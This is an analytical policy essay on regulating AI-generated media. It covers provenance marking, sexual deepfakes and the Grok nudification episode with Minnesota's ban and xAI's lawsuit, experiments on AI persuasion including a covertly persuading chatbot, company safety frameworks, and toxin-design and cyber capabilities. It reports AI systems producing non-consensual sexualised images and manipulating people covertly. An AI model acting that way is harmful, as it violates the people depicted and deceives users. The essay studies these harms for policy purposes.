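Supporters of marking can reply that it was never meant to stop determined deceivers and is worth having if it helps honest users, investigators and courts. The measurements support part of this reply. Most files from popular tools now carry a mark, and some watermarks survive uploading to social networks. So even if the platform had shown no label, a journalist could check the consultancy's video with the generator's own tool, unless the consultancy had removed the watermark.

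A positive result is strong evidence that AI made or altered the file. It doesn't prove that the minister never said the words, because someone may have used AI only to sharpen a real recording. It also doesn't identify who was responsible. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a gap between what provenance standards record and what forensic investigators need, and proposes embedding hidden information about the user's identity in the content. That would make fraud and defamation cases easier, but it would also let governments trace satirists. It also conflicts with the Commission's view that marks should not involve data about the creator.

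Finding no mark is much weaker evidence than finding one, and how weak depends on who might have made the fake. Suppose a court initially thinks a recording is equally likely to be real or fake, and an expert finds no mark. If 60% of such fakes carry a detectable mark and no real recordings do, the chance that this one is fake falls from 50% to 29%. But a political operative who fakes a minister's confession would probably take more care to avoid leaving a mark. If only 5% of fakes by such people carry one, the chance falls only to 49%.

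Someone with a genuine recording needs positive evidence that it is genuine. Some cameras provide this by signing each photograph as they take it. Leica sold the first such consumer model in October 2023. A signed original with a record of its edits would make the minister's denial much harder to sustain. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that provenance describes a file's history, not whether its content truthfully represents events. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, for example. Most people who witness something important also won't have a camera that signs its pictures, so courts can't treat a recording as suspect just because it is unsigned.

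Marks may be more immediately useful to regulators. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that providers must show in an audit that their marks work. An authority can test this by generating files and checking them for marks, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues did.

None of these studies measures how often a mark has helped to solve a case or convince a court. The argument that marking helps investigators therefore rests on encouraging but small tests of whether marks exist and survive. Investigators would benefit if platforms stopped discarding the metadata in the files they receive. TikTok already writes its own AI labels into the files that users download, so other platforms and investigators can read them.

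## Sexual deepfakes: removing images or banning the tools that make them

A label that every viewer noticed and believed would still do little for a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic video. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. Molly Kelly, whose husband had been the man's best friend for 20 years, was six months pregnant when she found out. She stopped going to work because she was afraid of where the pictures might be. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt, partly while helping to identify and warn the other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony to defend a state ban on nudification tools.

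Both women knew that the images were fake, and most of what they described would have happened even if everyone else had known too. Deception can add to the harm. Jessica Guistolise, the third witness, has to tell prospective employers what happened because she doesn't know where the images are, and an employer who found them might think they were real. But a law that applied only when somebody believed the images were real would not cover most of the harm.

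A law based on consent can punish people who publish sexual deepfakes and require platforms to remove the images, or it can stop companies from offering tools that make them.

### Removing images within 48 hours

The main US federal law regulating use is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

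The Act's other half applies to platforms, which had until 19 May 2026 to set up a complaints procedure, as Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025) advised clients. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. Because Congress imposed it, platforms can't avoid it by citing Section 230, as they did with California's AB 2655.

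As with defamatory fakes, platforms can delete sexual deepfakes even if nobody has found the culprit. Evidence that RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, gave to Minnesota's legislators suggests that more than half of victims don't know who was responsible. In those cases prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

The 48 hours start only when someone complains, which weakens the duty. Mallory Jones, whose account RAINN also passed on, did not know for more than seven months that a man had turned her Instagram photos into deepfakes and posted them with her name on several pornography sites. Each had hundreds of thousands of views. Even if the sites had removed them within 48 hours of a complaint from her, the deepfakes would already have been online for more than seven months. And if a man makes such images but never posts them, there is nothing to remove and no offence of publication,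 though the women in them may fear that he will post them.

A short deadline also means platforms may remove lawful material. They have two days to decide whether a complaint is genuine, and the Act protects them from liability for removing an image in good faith, so they will usually delete an image if in doubt. People could file false complaints to suppress consensual pornography or news photographs. But wrongly deleting a nude picture generally harms public debate less than wrongly deleting a video of a senator, so a quick procedure is easier to justify for sexual deepfakes than for political ones.

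Although the Act concerns consent, its definition of a fake depends on realism. A "digital forgery" must be an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. A crude composite of a schoolgirl's face on another body could humiliate her and still fall outside the definition. It is also uncertain whether a prominent "AI-generated" label would take a realistic image outside it. Judges have good reason to reject that defence, since it would let anyone publish a realistic fake nude of a neighbour by labelling it as AI-generated.

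### Grok's eleven days

The number of images also makes removal harder. According to the RAINN material, more than 24 million people used "nudify" apps in a single month, and 16 nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Most of these were specialist services, but in the last days of 2025, a general-purpose model on a large social network began producing the same kind of images.

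The model was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. A new feature let X users edit a picture with Grok and post the result with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok generated about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in the first 11 days. These made up roughly 65% of all the images it produced, and about 23,000 of them seemed to depict children.

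The researchers counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the estimate of 3 million includes images that were not nudes, and some of the images may have been lawful. Even so, platforms would have struggled to keep up through removal alone. At the estimated rate, Grok would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act gives a platform to delete one.

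Governments reacted within weeks, mostly using existing laws. French prosecutors opened an investigation, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, treated Grok as a system subject to design duties under the Online Safety Act. Authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan also put pressure on X, according to Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In the United States, eight senators wrote to X and other AI companies on 13 January, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI ten days later, as National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) reported.

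In mid-January xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. It also said it would block such edits for users in places where they were illegal (Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). The episode is a rough before-and-after test of controlling the generator, because the company changed what the model would do while the model and the social network stayed the same.

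Reuters reporters tested Grok that January, after the restrictions, using photographs of themselves and colleagues. The public Grok account on X was producing far fewer sexualised images than before, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them in most of the tests, even when the reporters said that the person pictured had not consented. Control at the generator seems to have worked where xAI applied it, but xAI did not apply it everywhere. This evidence is rough because bad publicity and fear of prosecution may also have discouraged users, and because the 11-day count covers only the period before the restrictions.

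People kept trying to make these images. In court papers from July 2026, xAI said it had so far that year suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes on suspected child abuse material to the police. It counted 244 arrests. That is about one for every 290 reports, although one person may account for many reports and investigations take time. xAI has also begun to sue users who it says evaded its filters.

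These figures can support either kind of rule. They suggest that filters let a good deal through, since xAI wouldn't otherwise have had so much to report. They also show that a company running the generator on its own computers can see who made an image, which a platform that only hosts the image usually can't. The police could therefore enforce laws on use more easily against Grok's users than against the anonymous man who posted pictures of Mallory Jones.

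### When one company makes and spreads the image

Laws on platforms traditionally separate capabilities, such as hosting and search, from the content that users supply. Just Security argues that Grok ended this separation, because X's own model produced the picture in response to a simple request, so X was more than a host. If a company deletes the picture and punishes the user, the next user can make another one. The article concludes that regulators need to govern what models can do, and compares a model that readily makes such images to a defective product.

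The argument works well for X, but many generators and platforms have different owners, so different companies control the capability and the content. Suppose a boy uses a specialist app to undress a photograph of a classmate and posts the result on Instagram. The app's owner cannot delete the post, and Meta, which can, had no part in making the image.

Part of the argument still holds, because the app produced the picture on demand, just as Grok did. It makes little difference to the girl that the app's owner doesn't run a social network, and a rule for generators is equally justified in both cases. The case for treating the platform as the maker, however, depends on common ownership. X can't claim to be only a host for images made with Grok, but Meta could still make that claim about an image made with somebody else's app.

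The article also goes too far in suggesting that rules on content can't meaningfully reduce the risk. Removing an image limits how many people see it, even though it doesn't prevent the next one, and the duty to look for identical copies stops some of the reposting. If the generator is an anonymous website abroad, the platform may be the only company the law can reach. Regulating generators reduces the burden of removing images, but removal is still necessary.

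The criticism of geoblocking is more persuasive. Blocking by the user's location protects people only from users in the blocked country, because the filter isn't based on where the person in the photograph lives. If Grok refused to undress anyone for users in Britain, someone in another country could still use it to undress a British woman and send the picture to her colleagues. British users could also get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location. The article recommends that X apply the restriction worldwide.

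### How strict a ban on tools should be

Minnesota passed the first US state ban on nudification technology in May 2026, by 132 votes to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate. The *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* (HF 1606) took effect on 1 August. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or doing so on their behalf. It also bars everyone from advertising services that nudify pictures.

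"Nudifying" a picture means altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) explains that "intimate part" covers more than nudity usually does, because it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

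The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 100 successful requests could cost a company up to $50 million. The state doesn't have to prove that the company knew about any of them, and the company can be penalized even if it had tried to prevent them or the person depicted had agreed. The law doesn't penalize users.

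HF 1606 exempts tools that require users to apply substantial technological or artistic skill and judgement of their own. An artist could therefore make the same picture in Photoshop lawfully, at least under this statute, and it would violate the woman depicted as much as one made with Grok. The exemption makes sense only if the aim is to limit how many of these pictures are made. Few people have the skill and patience to make them by hand, whereas Kelly told legislators that a 12-year-old could make one with the banned tools between classes.

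Other governments have written less strict laws. In 2025, Texas made owners of websites and apps liable if they knew the person shown had not agreed to the image, or if they failed to remove it promptly after a complaint. The EU's ban also takes consent and adequate safeguards into account.

| | Minnesota HF 1606 | Texas law of 2025 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Whoever owns or controls the tool, and its advertisers | The owner of the website or app | Providers and users of the AI system |
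| Does consent make the image lawful? | No | Yes | Yes, if explicit |
| Does the company's knowledge matter? | No | Yes, but ignoring a complaint is enough | No, though safeguards do |
| Do good safeguards protect the company? | No | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages | Damages and possibly criminal penalties | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies |

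In January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal, British ministers said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to supply tools designed for creating intimate images without consent. This design test resembles the Fraud Act offence of supplying articles designed for fraud. It suits specialist nudification apps, some of which advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want". But it would probably not cover Grok, which xAI designed to do many other things.

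In Shavell's model, the Minnesota law roughly corresponds to strict liability and the EU law to negligence. But strict liability gives a company the right incentives in that model only if what it pays equals the harm it causes. A penalty of $500,000 might be too small for a video that ruins somebody's life, and it is too large for a picture of a consenting adult in swimming trunks. If the maximum penalty far exceeds the harm in most cases, a company will also block many lawful pictures.

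That overblocking may not matter much. Grok's other uses, including colouring pages and restored family photographs, don't involve undressing anybody, and xAI told the court that it could switch off the relevant editing feature separately. Nudification is easier to filter than voice cloning, because refusing nearly every request to undress a real person would affect very few people with a legitimate purpose. The main exception is when the person depicted has consented, which a generator can hardly verify. According to the RAINN material, one study found that fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent.

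### xAI's case against Minnesota

On 27 July 2026, five days before HF 1606 was due to take effect, xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general. The company accepted that the state may stop people from distributing fake nudes without consent, but argued that the law went much further and violated the First Amendment. In August, the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

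The first rulings rested mostly on timing. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law (Frank (2026), in *Order*). On 4 September, he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. He said a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not consider whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

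The law had already changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. A change confined to one state has the usual weakness of geoblocking, and it may not protect xAI from lawsuits. HF 1606 gives courts jurisdiction if either the plaintiff or the defendant lives in Minnesota, so a woman in Minneapolis could try to sue over a picture that somebody in Wisconsin made of her. xAI would presumably reply that Minnesota can't regulate what happens in Wisconsin.

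xAI appealed on the day it lost. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February, the same court had refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law for a legislator who waited 16 months to sue. It may simply have thought three months more excusable, or it may think that xAI has the better case. As of early November the appeal was pending, and no court had explained whether the ban is constitutional.

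#### Whether a tool is speech

Minnesota argues that HF 1606 regulates conduct. On this view, Grok is a tool, and the state has restricted one of its functions, just as Congress restricted software for breaking the digital locks on films. Courts have upheld that restriction, and one compared trafficking in such software to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops. If judges accept Minnesota's argument, they will apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary. HF 1606 would have a good chance of passing that test.

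The comparison isn't exact, because a court can describe what lock-breaking software does without mentioning what is in the film, but it can't tell whether Grok has violated HF 1606 without looking at what the picture shows. That makes it hard to accept that the law ignores content. Minnesota has a better argument based on the kind of content it is restricting. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, said in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* that the state probably has a stronger case than California had with its election law, because California was restricting political speech. Kosseff also thought that xAI had strong arguments, and that courts still have to decide whether the rights at stake belong to the company, the person who types the request or the people who see the result.

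Minnesota argues that xAI can't rely on its users' rights, because the company forbids them to nudify people and has sued some of them. The argument is clever but may be too narrow. xAI may refuse to make a satirical picture of a shirtless politician for fear of a penalty, and its rules against sexual abuse don't put it in conflict with the user who wants that picture.

#### The existing laws as an alternative

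If strict scrutiny applies instead, Minnesota has to show that no less restrictive law would work as well. xAI points to existing laws on use, including the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's own statute on sexual deepfakes. These laws punish people who spread the images and require platforms to remove them, without restricting what generators may produce.

Minnesota replies that such laws act too late. Someone has to find the picture, the site needs a procedure for removing it, and a prosecutor needs an identifiable person within the state's reach. The state's lawyers compare this to putting out buckets in a flooding room while the leak continues. They also argue that the victim's dignity is injured when the tool creates the picture, so even immediate removal would not undo the harm.

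This reply is convincing for pictures that the victim never finds, or finds after months. Minnesota's case is weaker when it cites the flood of images from Grok as proof that existing law has failed. Those images appeared in January, four months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so they are not evidence of how well that rule works. But criminal penalties for publishing were already in force, and they failed to deter many people.

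#### Satire and consent

xAI also objects that HF 1606 has no exceptions for satire, art, medicine or consent. Minnesota answers that satire is safe, because the law covers only pictures that a reasonable person would take to show the person's real body. The Eighth Circuit used similar reasoning when it held that Christopher Kohls's labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the state's election law.

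But that answer could create a serious gap. If a label is enough to stop a picture from being believable, a nudification app could print "AI-generated" across every image and claim to comply with the law. The women who testified would gain almost nothing from the label. Minnesota could avoid this by reading "realistic" as a description of how the body looks, whatever the label says. Under that reading, though, a realistic picture of a bare-chested politician would be illegal even if everybody knew it was a joke. A test borrowed from laws on deception doesn't suit sexual deepfakes, which do harm even when nobody is deceived.

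On consent, Minnesota says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true of most people, but a photograph wouldn't show a patient the likely result of breast surgery. The state could have made a narrow exception for people who upload their own picture and verify their identity. Some abusers would try to exploit the exception, but it would remove one of xAI's better objections.

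#### What a company has to know

The company's state of mind may be the most important issue. HF 1606 imposes liability even if a company didn't know about a particular use and had tried to stop it. In the MPR interview, Kosseff said this could have a chilling effect on the whole technology, and that xAI's position is that it has no business case for offering the technology in Minnesota. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) wrote in November that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company can be liable.

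In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held unconstitutional a Los Angeles law that made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in the shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. The Court reasoned that cautious booksellers would stock only the books they had read, and customers would lose access to many lawful ones. An AI company that fears a penalty for every mistake has the same reason to refuse doubtful requests.

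Unlike a bookseller, who can't read every book, a company can run an automated check on every picture its model makes, which favours Minnesota. Minnesota also says that xAI plainly knows how to detect and count illegal uses, since it boasts of its reports and suspensions, and that it can't ignore them. But this shows only that xAI might be liable under a law that required knowledge or recklessness, not that the state can omit the requirement. The requirement also protects a small company whose excellent filter fails once.

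A standard of actual knowledge, like the one in Texas, may be too weak. A company that runs a generator rarely knows whether the woman in a photograph has consented, so it could wait for a complaint, and by then the image exists. Under a duty to take reasonable precautions, a company that launched an undressing feature with no real filter would be liable from the first image, but one that had tested its filters thoroughly would not be liable for an occasional failure. If Minnesota loses in court, it could rewrite its law this way and would probably keep most of the protection.

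### Models that anyone can download

All these laws work best against a company that runs the generator for its customers, but people can download models instead. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 publicly available model variants for making deepfakes of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women.

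Most of these variants are small files that adapt a general open-weight image model to one person's appearance. Making one takes as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The download count doesn't show how many fake nudes were made, since people also use such files for other kinds of pictures, and some downloads presumably produced no images. But one download can produce thousands of images, and no company sees any of them.

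HF 1606 is hard to apply to these files because it covers whoever "owns or controls" the software, and the developer of an open-weight model no longer controls the copy on somebody's computer. A developer might also invoke the exemption for technical skill, although it is not clear that installing a program counts as using skill to shape a picture. The EU ban covers use as well as supply, but the AI Act's exemption for personal, non-professional activity may well protect people who make the pictures at home, so other laws would have to cover them.

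The websites that host the files are easier to regulate. The Oxford researchers could count the variants because people had posted them on public sites with search boxes and download counts. Civitai, the best known of these sites, banned material depicting real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. A person who can't find a ready-made file has to make one, which takes some knowledge and effort. Hosting sites can therefore help limit access, even though files can move to more obscure sites.

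Minnesota cites the Supreme Court's *Grokster* ruling on file sharing, in which the Court said that going after a distributor may be the only practical option when a product has too many infringing users to pursue. That ruling did little to stop file sharing, but xAI is an easier target than the makers of file-sharing software were, because Grok only works while xAI keeps its computers running. An open-weight model is more like file-sharing software, because people can run it on their own computers without the developer's help.

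How much a ban achieves depends on how many people would switch to a downloaded model if the easy tools disappeared, and there is no good estimate of that number. Teenagers who use a phone to turn a classmate's prom photo into a fake nude seem unlikely to buy a graphics card and learn to run an image model, but a man who made such pictures of more than 80 women he knew might. A ban could therefore prevent a large share of cases without stopping some of the most determined offenders.

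For those offenders, the remaining option is to punish making the picture. Since early 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody shares it. This is a use rule that doesn't require deception, and it applies whichever model the offender used. The police will usually learn of the crime only if someone finds the pictures.

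## What changes when the capability is more dangerous

The police can still do something useful about a fake nude months after someone made it. They could do far less about an engineered virus that they discovered only when people fell ill. Use rules suit most fakes fairly well because a bank, a platform or a court usually has a chance to limit the damage afterwards. Five questions help to decide whether they would also be enough for another capability:

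1. Does the harm depend on deceiving someone?
2. Can anyone stop the harm after the output exists?
3. Can the authorities find offenders and make them pay?
4. Is the harm reversible?
5. Is there another point of control, outside the AI system?

The question about deception determines only whether a law against deception fits. If it doesn't, another rule on use may fit, such as a law against hacking or murder. The other four questions determine whether any rule that applies only after misuse is enough.

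| | Voice-clone fraud | Mass persuasion | Cyberattacks | Toxins and pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm depend on deception? | Yes | No, since accurate arguments also persuade | Phishing does, but breaking into faulty software doesn't | No |
| Can anyone stop it once the output exists? | Often, if a bank acts quickly | Partly, because opponents can reply | Sometimes, if defenders fix the flaw first | Yes, until someone makes and releases the agent |
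| Can the authorities find offenders and make them pay? | Seldom, if they are abroad | Often there is no offence | Seldom, if they are abroad or work for a state | Perhaps, but nobody can pay for thousands of deaths |
| Is the harm reversible? | Mostly, with a refund | Opinions can change back, but an election result stands | Systems recover, but stolen secrets stay stolen | No |
| Is there another point of control? | Banks and phone networks | Platforms, though they can't easily police private chats | Software makers and network owners | Suppliers of chemicals and synthetic DNA |
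| Are use rules enough? | Mostly, if banks share the burden | Probably, for now | No | No |

A bad answer to one question matters less when the answer to another is good. For example, fraudsters abroad are hard to catch, but a bank can stop payments to them and refund their victims. For toxins and pathogens, almost every answer is bad, so preventing harm depends heavily on controlling the materials needed to make them.

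### Persuasion without a lie

Suppose the Viennese consultancy replaces its fake videos with a chatbot that argues with voters about pensions. If the chatbot discloses that it is AI and its arguments are accurate, it deceives nobody, even if it changes a million votes. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. A law against deception can cover only manipulation.

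AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

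| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

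The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. A rule against false claims would therefore remove some of the AI's material, but an AI restricted to the truth could still overwhelm a human opponent with facts.

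The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

But these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Roughly four and a half months after the original conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

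The participants had also agreed to a long conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

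Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may explain much of the difference. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

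A shift of 1 point could still matter if a company covertly steered a chatbot that most of the electorate used. But a 1-point shift in opinion on one policy is not the same as a 1-point shift in votes, and a whistleblower could expose the company. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments but finds no evidence that it does so outside them. That is reassuring, though private conversations are hard for outsiders to study.

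#### Disclosing the purpose

A use rule for persuasion could require campaigns to reveal what their chatbots are trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved people 12.6 points toward the policy when they saw no notice and 13.1 points when they saw a prominent AI label. When they also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

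Almost everyone remembered the label, but it still failed, probably because they already knew they were talking to an AI. The EU makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots. Extending it to chatbots would be fairly easy. It would work best on the consultancy and other organisations that regulators can audit, since a foreign influence operation could lie about its purpose.

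Developers can also limit deception without stopping their models from persuading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were allowed to lie could both raise and lower belief in the theories. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Honest campaigners can still do nearly everything they need with a model that has been told to be accurate, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave that instruction out.

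### How OpenAI and Google classify persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to include persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This is close to replacing a capability rule with use rules, except that OpenAI also trains its models to follow the behaviour rules.

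OpenAI reserves the framework for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Persuasion doesn't fit the last criterion well because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Some critics objected to the decision. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

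Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to outside users. Google still calls the threshold exploratory. This version dates from April and was still the latest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

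The companies' decisions differ more than their reasoning. Google recommends the same level of security against theft for models that cross its thresholds for manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. But it argues that manipulation doesn't warrant costlier protection, because the harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself.

European rules have brought the companies' policies closer together. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published by the Commission in July 2025, lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements. It puts manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, but manipulation is the only one of the four without defined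 levels of danger. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

On present evidence, OpenAI is probably right that monitoring matters more than laboratory tests, because tests can't show whether anyone will choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. But tests don't restrict users, and they could give early warning if covert persuasion became much stronger. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that measure both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. The second measurement is particularly useful because rules on users wouldn't stop a model from manipulating people without instructions.

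### Toxins and pathogens

In 2021, two researchers tested whether someone could misuse MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new medicines. They changed it to favour toxic molecules, which it normally avoids. Running on a six-year-old laptop, it produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, according to Anderljung and Hazell. The program predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons such as VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from publicly available data and software.

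Labelling the list as AI-generated would protect nobody. A law against distributing it wouldn't be enough either, because someone planning an attack doesn't need to publish anything. Murder and possession of chemical weapons are already crimes, but the threat of prison may not deter a person who is willing to die, and convicting an attacker can't compensate the people they killed.

The toxicity figures on the list were predictions, however, and an attacker would still have to make a chemical and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on these physical steps probably matter even more than controls on AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts dangerous chemicals and many of their ingredients. Governments could also require companies that make custom chemicals to screen orders and report suspicious ones to the police. Companies that make custom DNA can similarly check their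 customers and the sequences they request.

Screening by suppliers, like a bank's check on an account holder's name, works whichever model the wrongdoer used, and even if they used none. It works less well against new dangers, because a screener looking for known threats may not recognise them. It also leaves a gap wherever suppliers have no duty to screen. These weaknesses are a reason to control the design stage too.

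Some weapons are physically harder to make than others. OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats partly because a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are very hard to get even with a perfect explanation of nuclear physics from an AI model. Someone working with chemicals or biology may face lower physical barriers, so the knowledge a model supplies matters more.

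Anderljung and Hazell suggest that drug-design models should run only on their developers' computers. Developers could then block designs above a certain level of toxicity, let approved researchers apply for access, and keep logs for investigators. Unlike a ban on imitating politicians' voices, which a film-maker may have a good reason to do, such a filter would burden few people, because hardly anyone outside a few laboratories needs to design a nerve agent.

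### Cyberattacks and restricted access

Cyberattacks fall between persuasion and pathogens. Phishing depends on deceiving someone, and email filters can catch much of it. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program may not need to deceive anyone, and the program's maker can't fix the flaw if it doesn't know about it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided it needed stronger safeguards. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google said at the end of that month it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.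 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

These are capability rules that companies have imposed on themselves, and they can let defenders use a model first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can have an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available.

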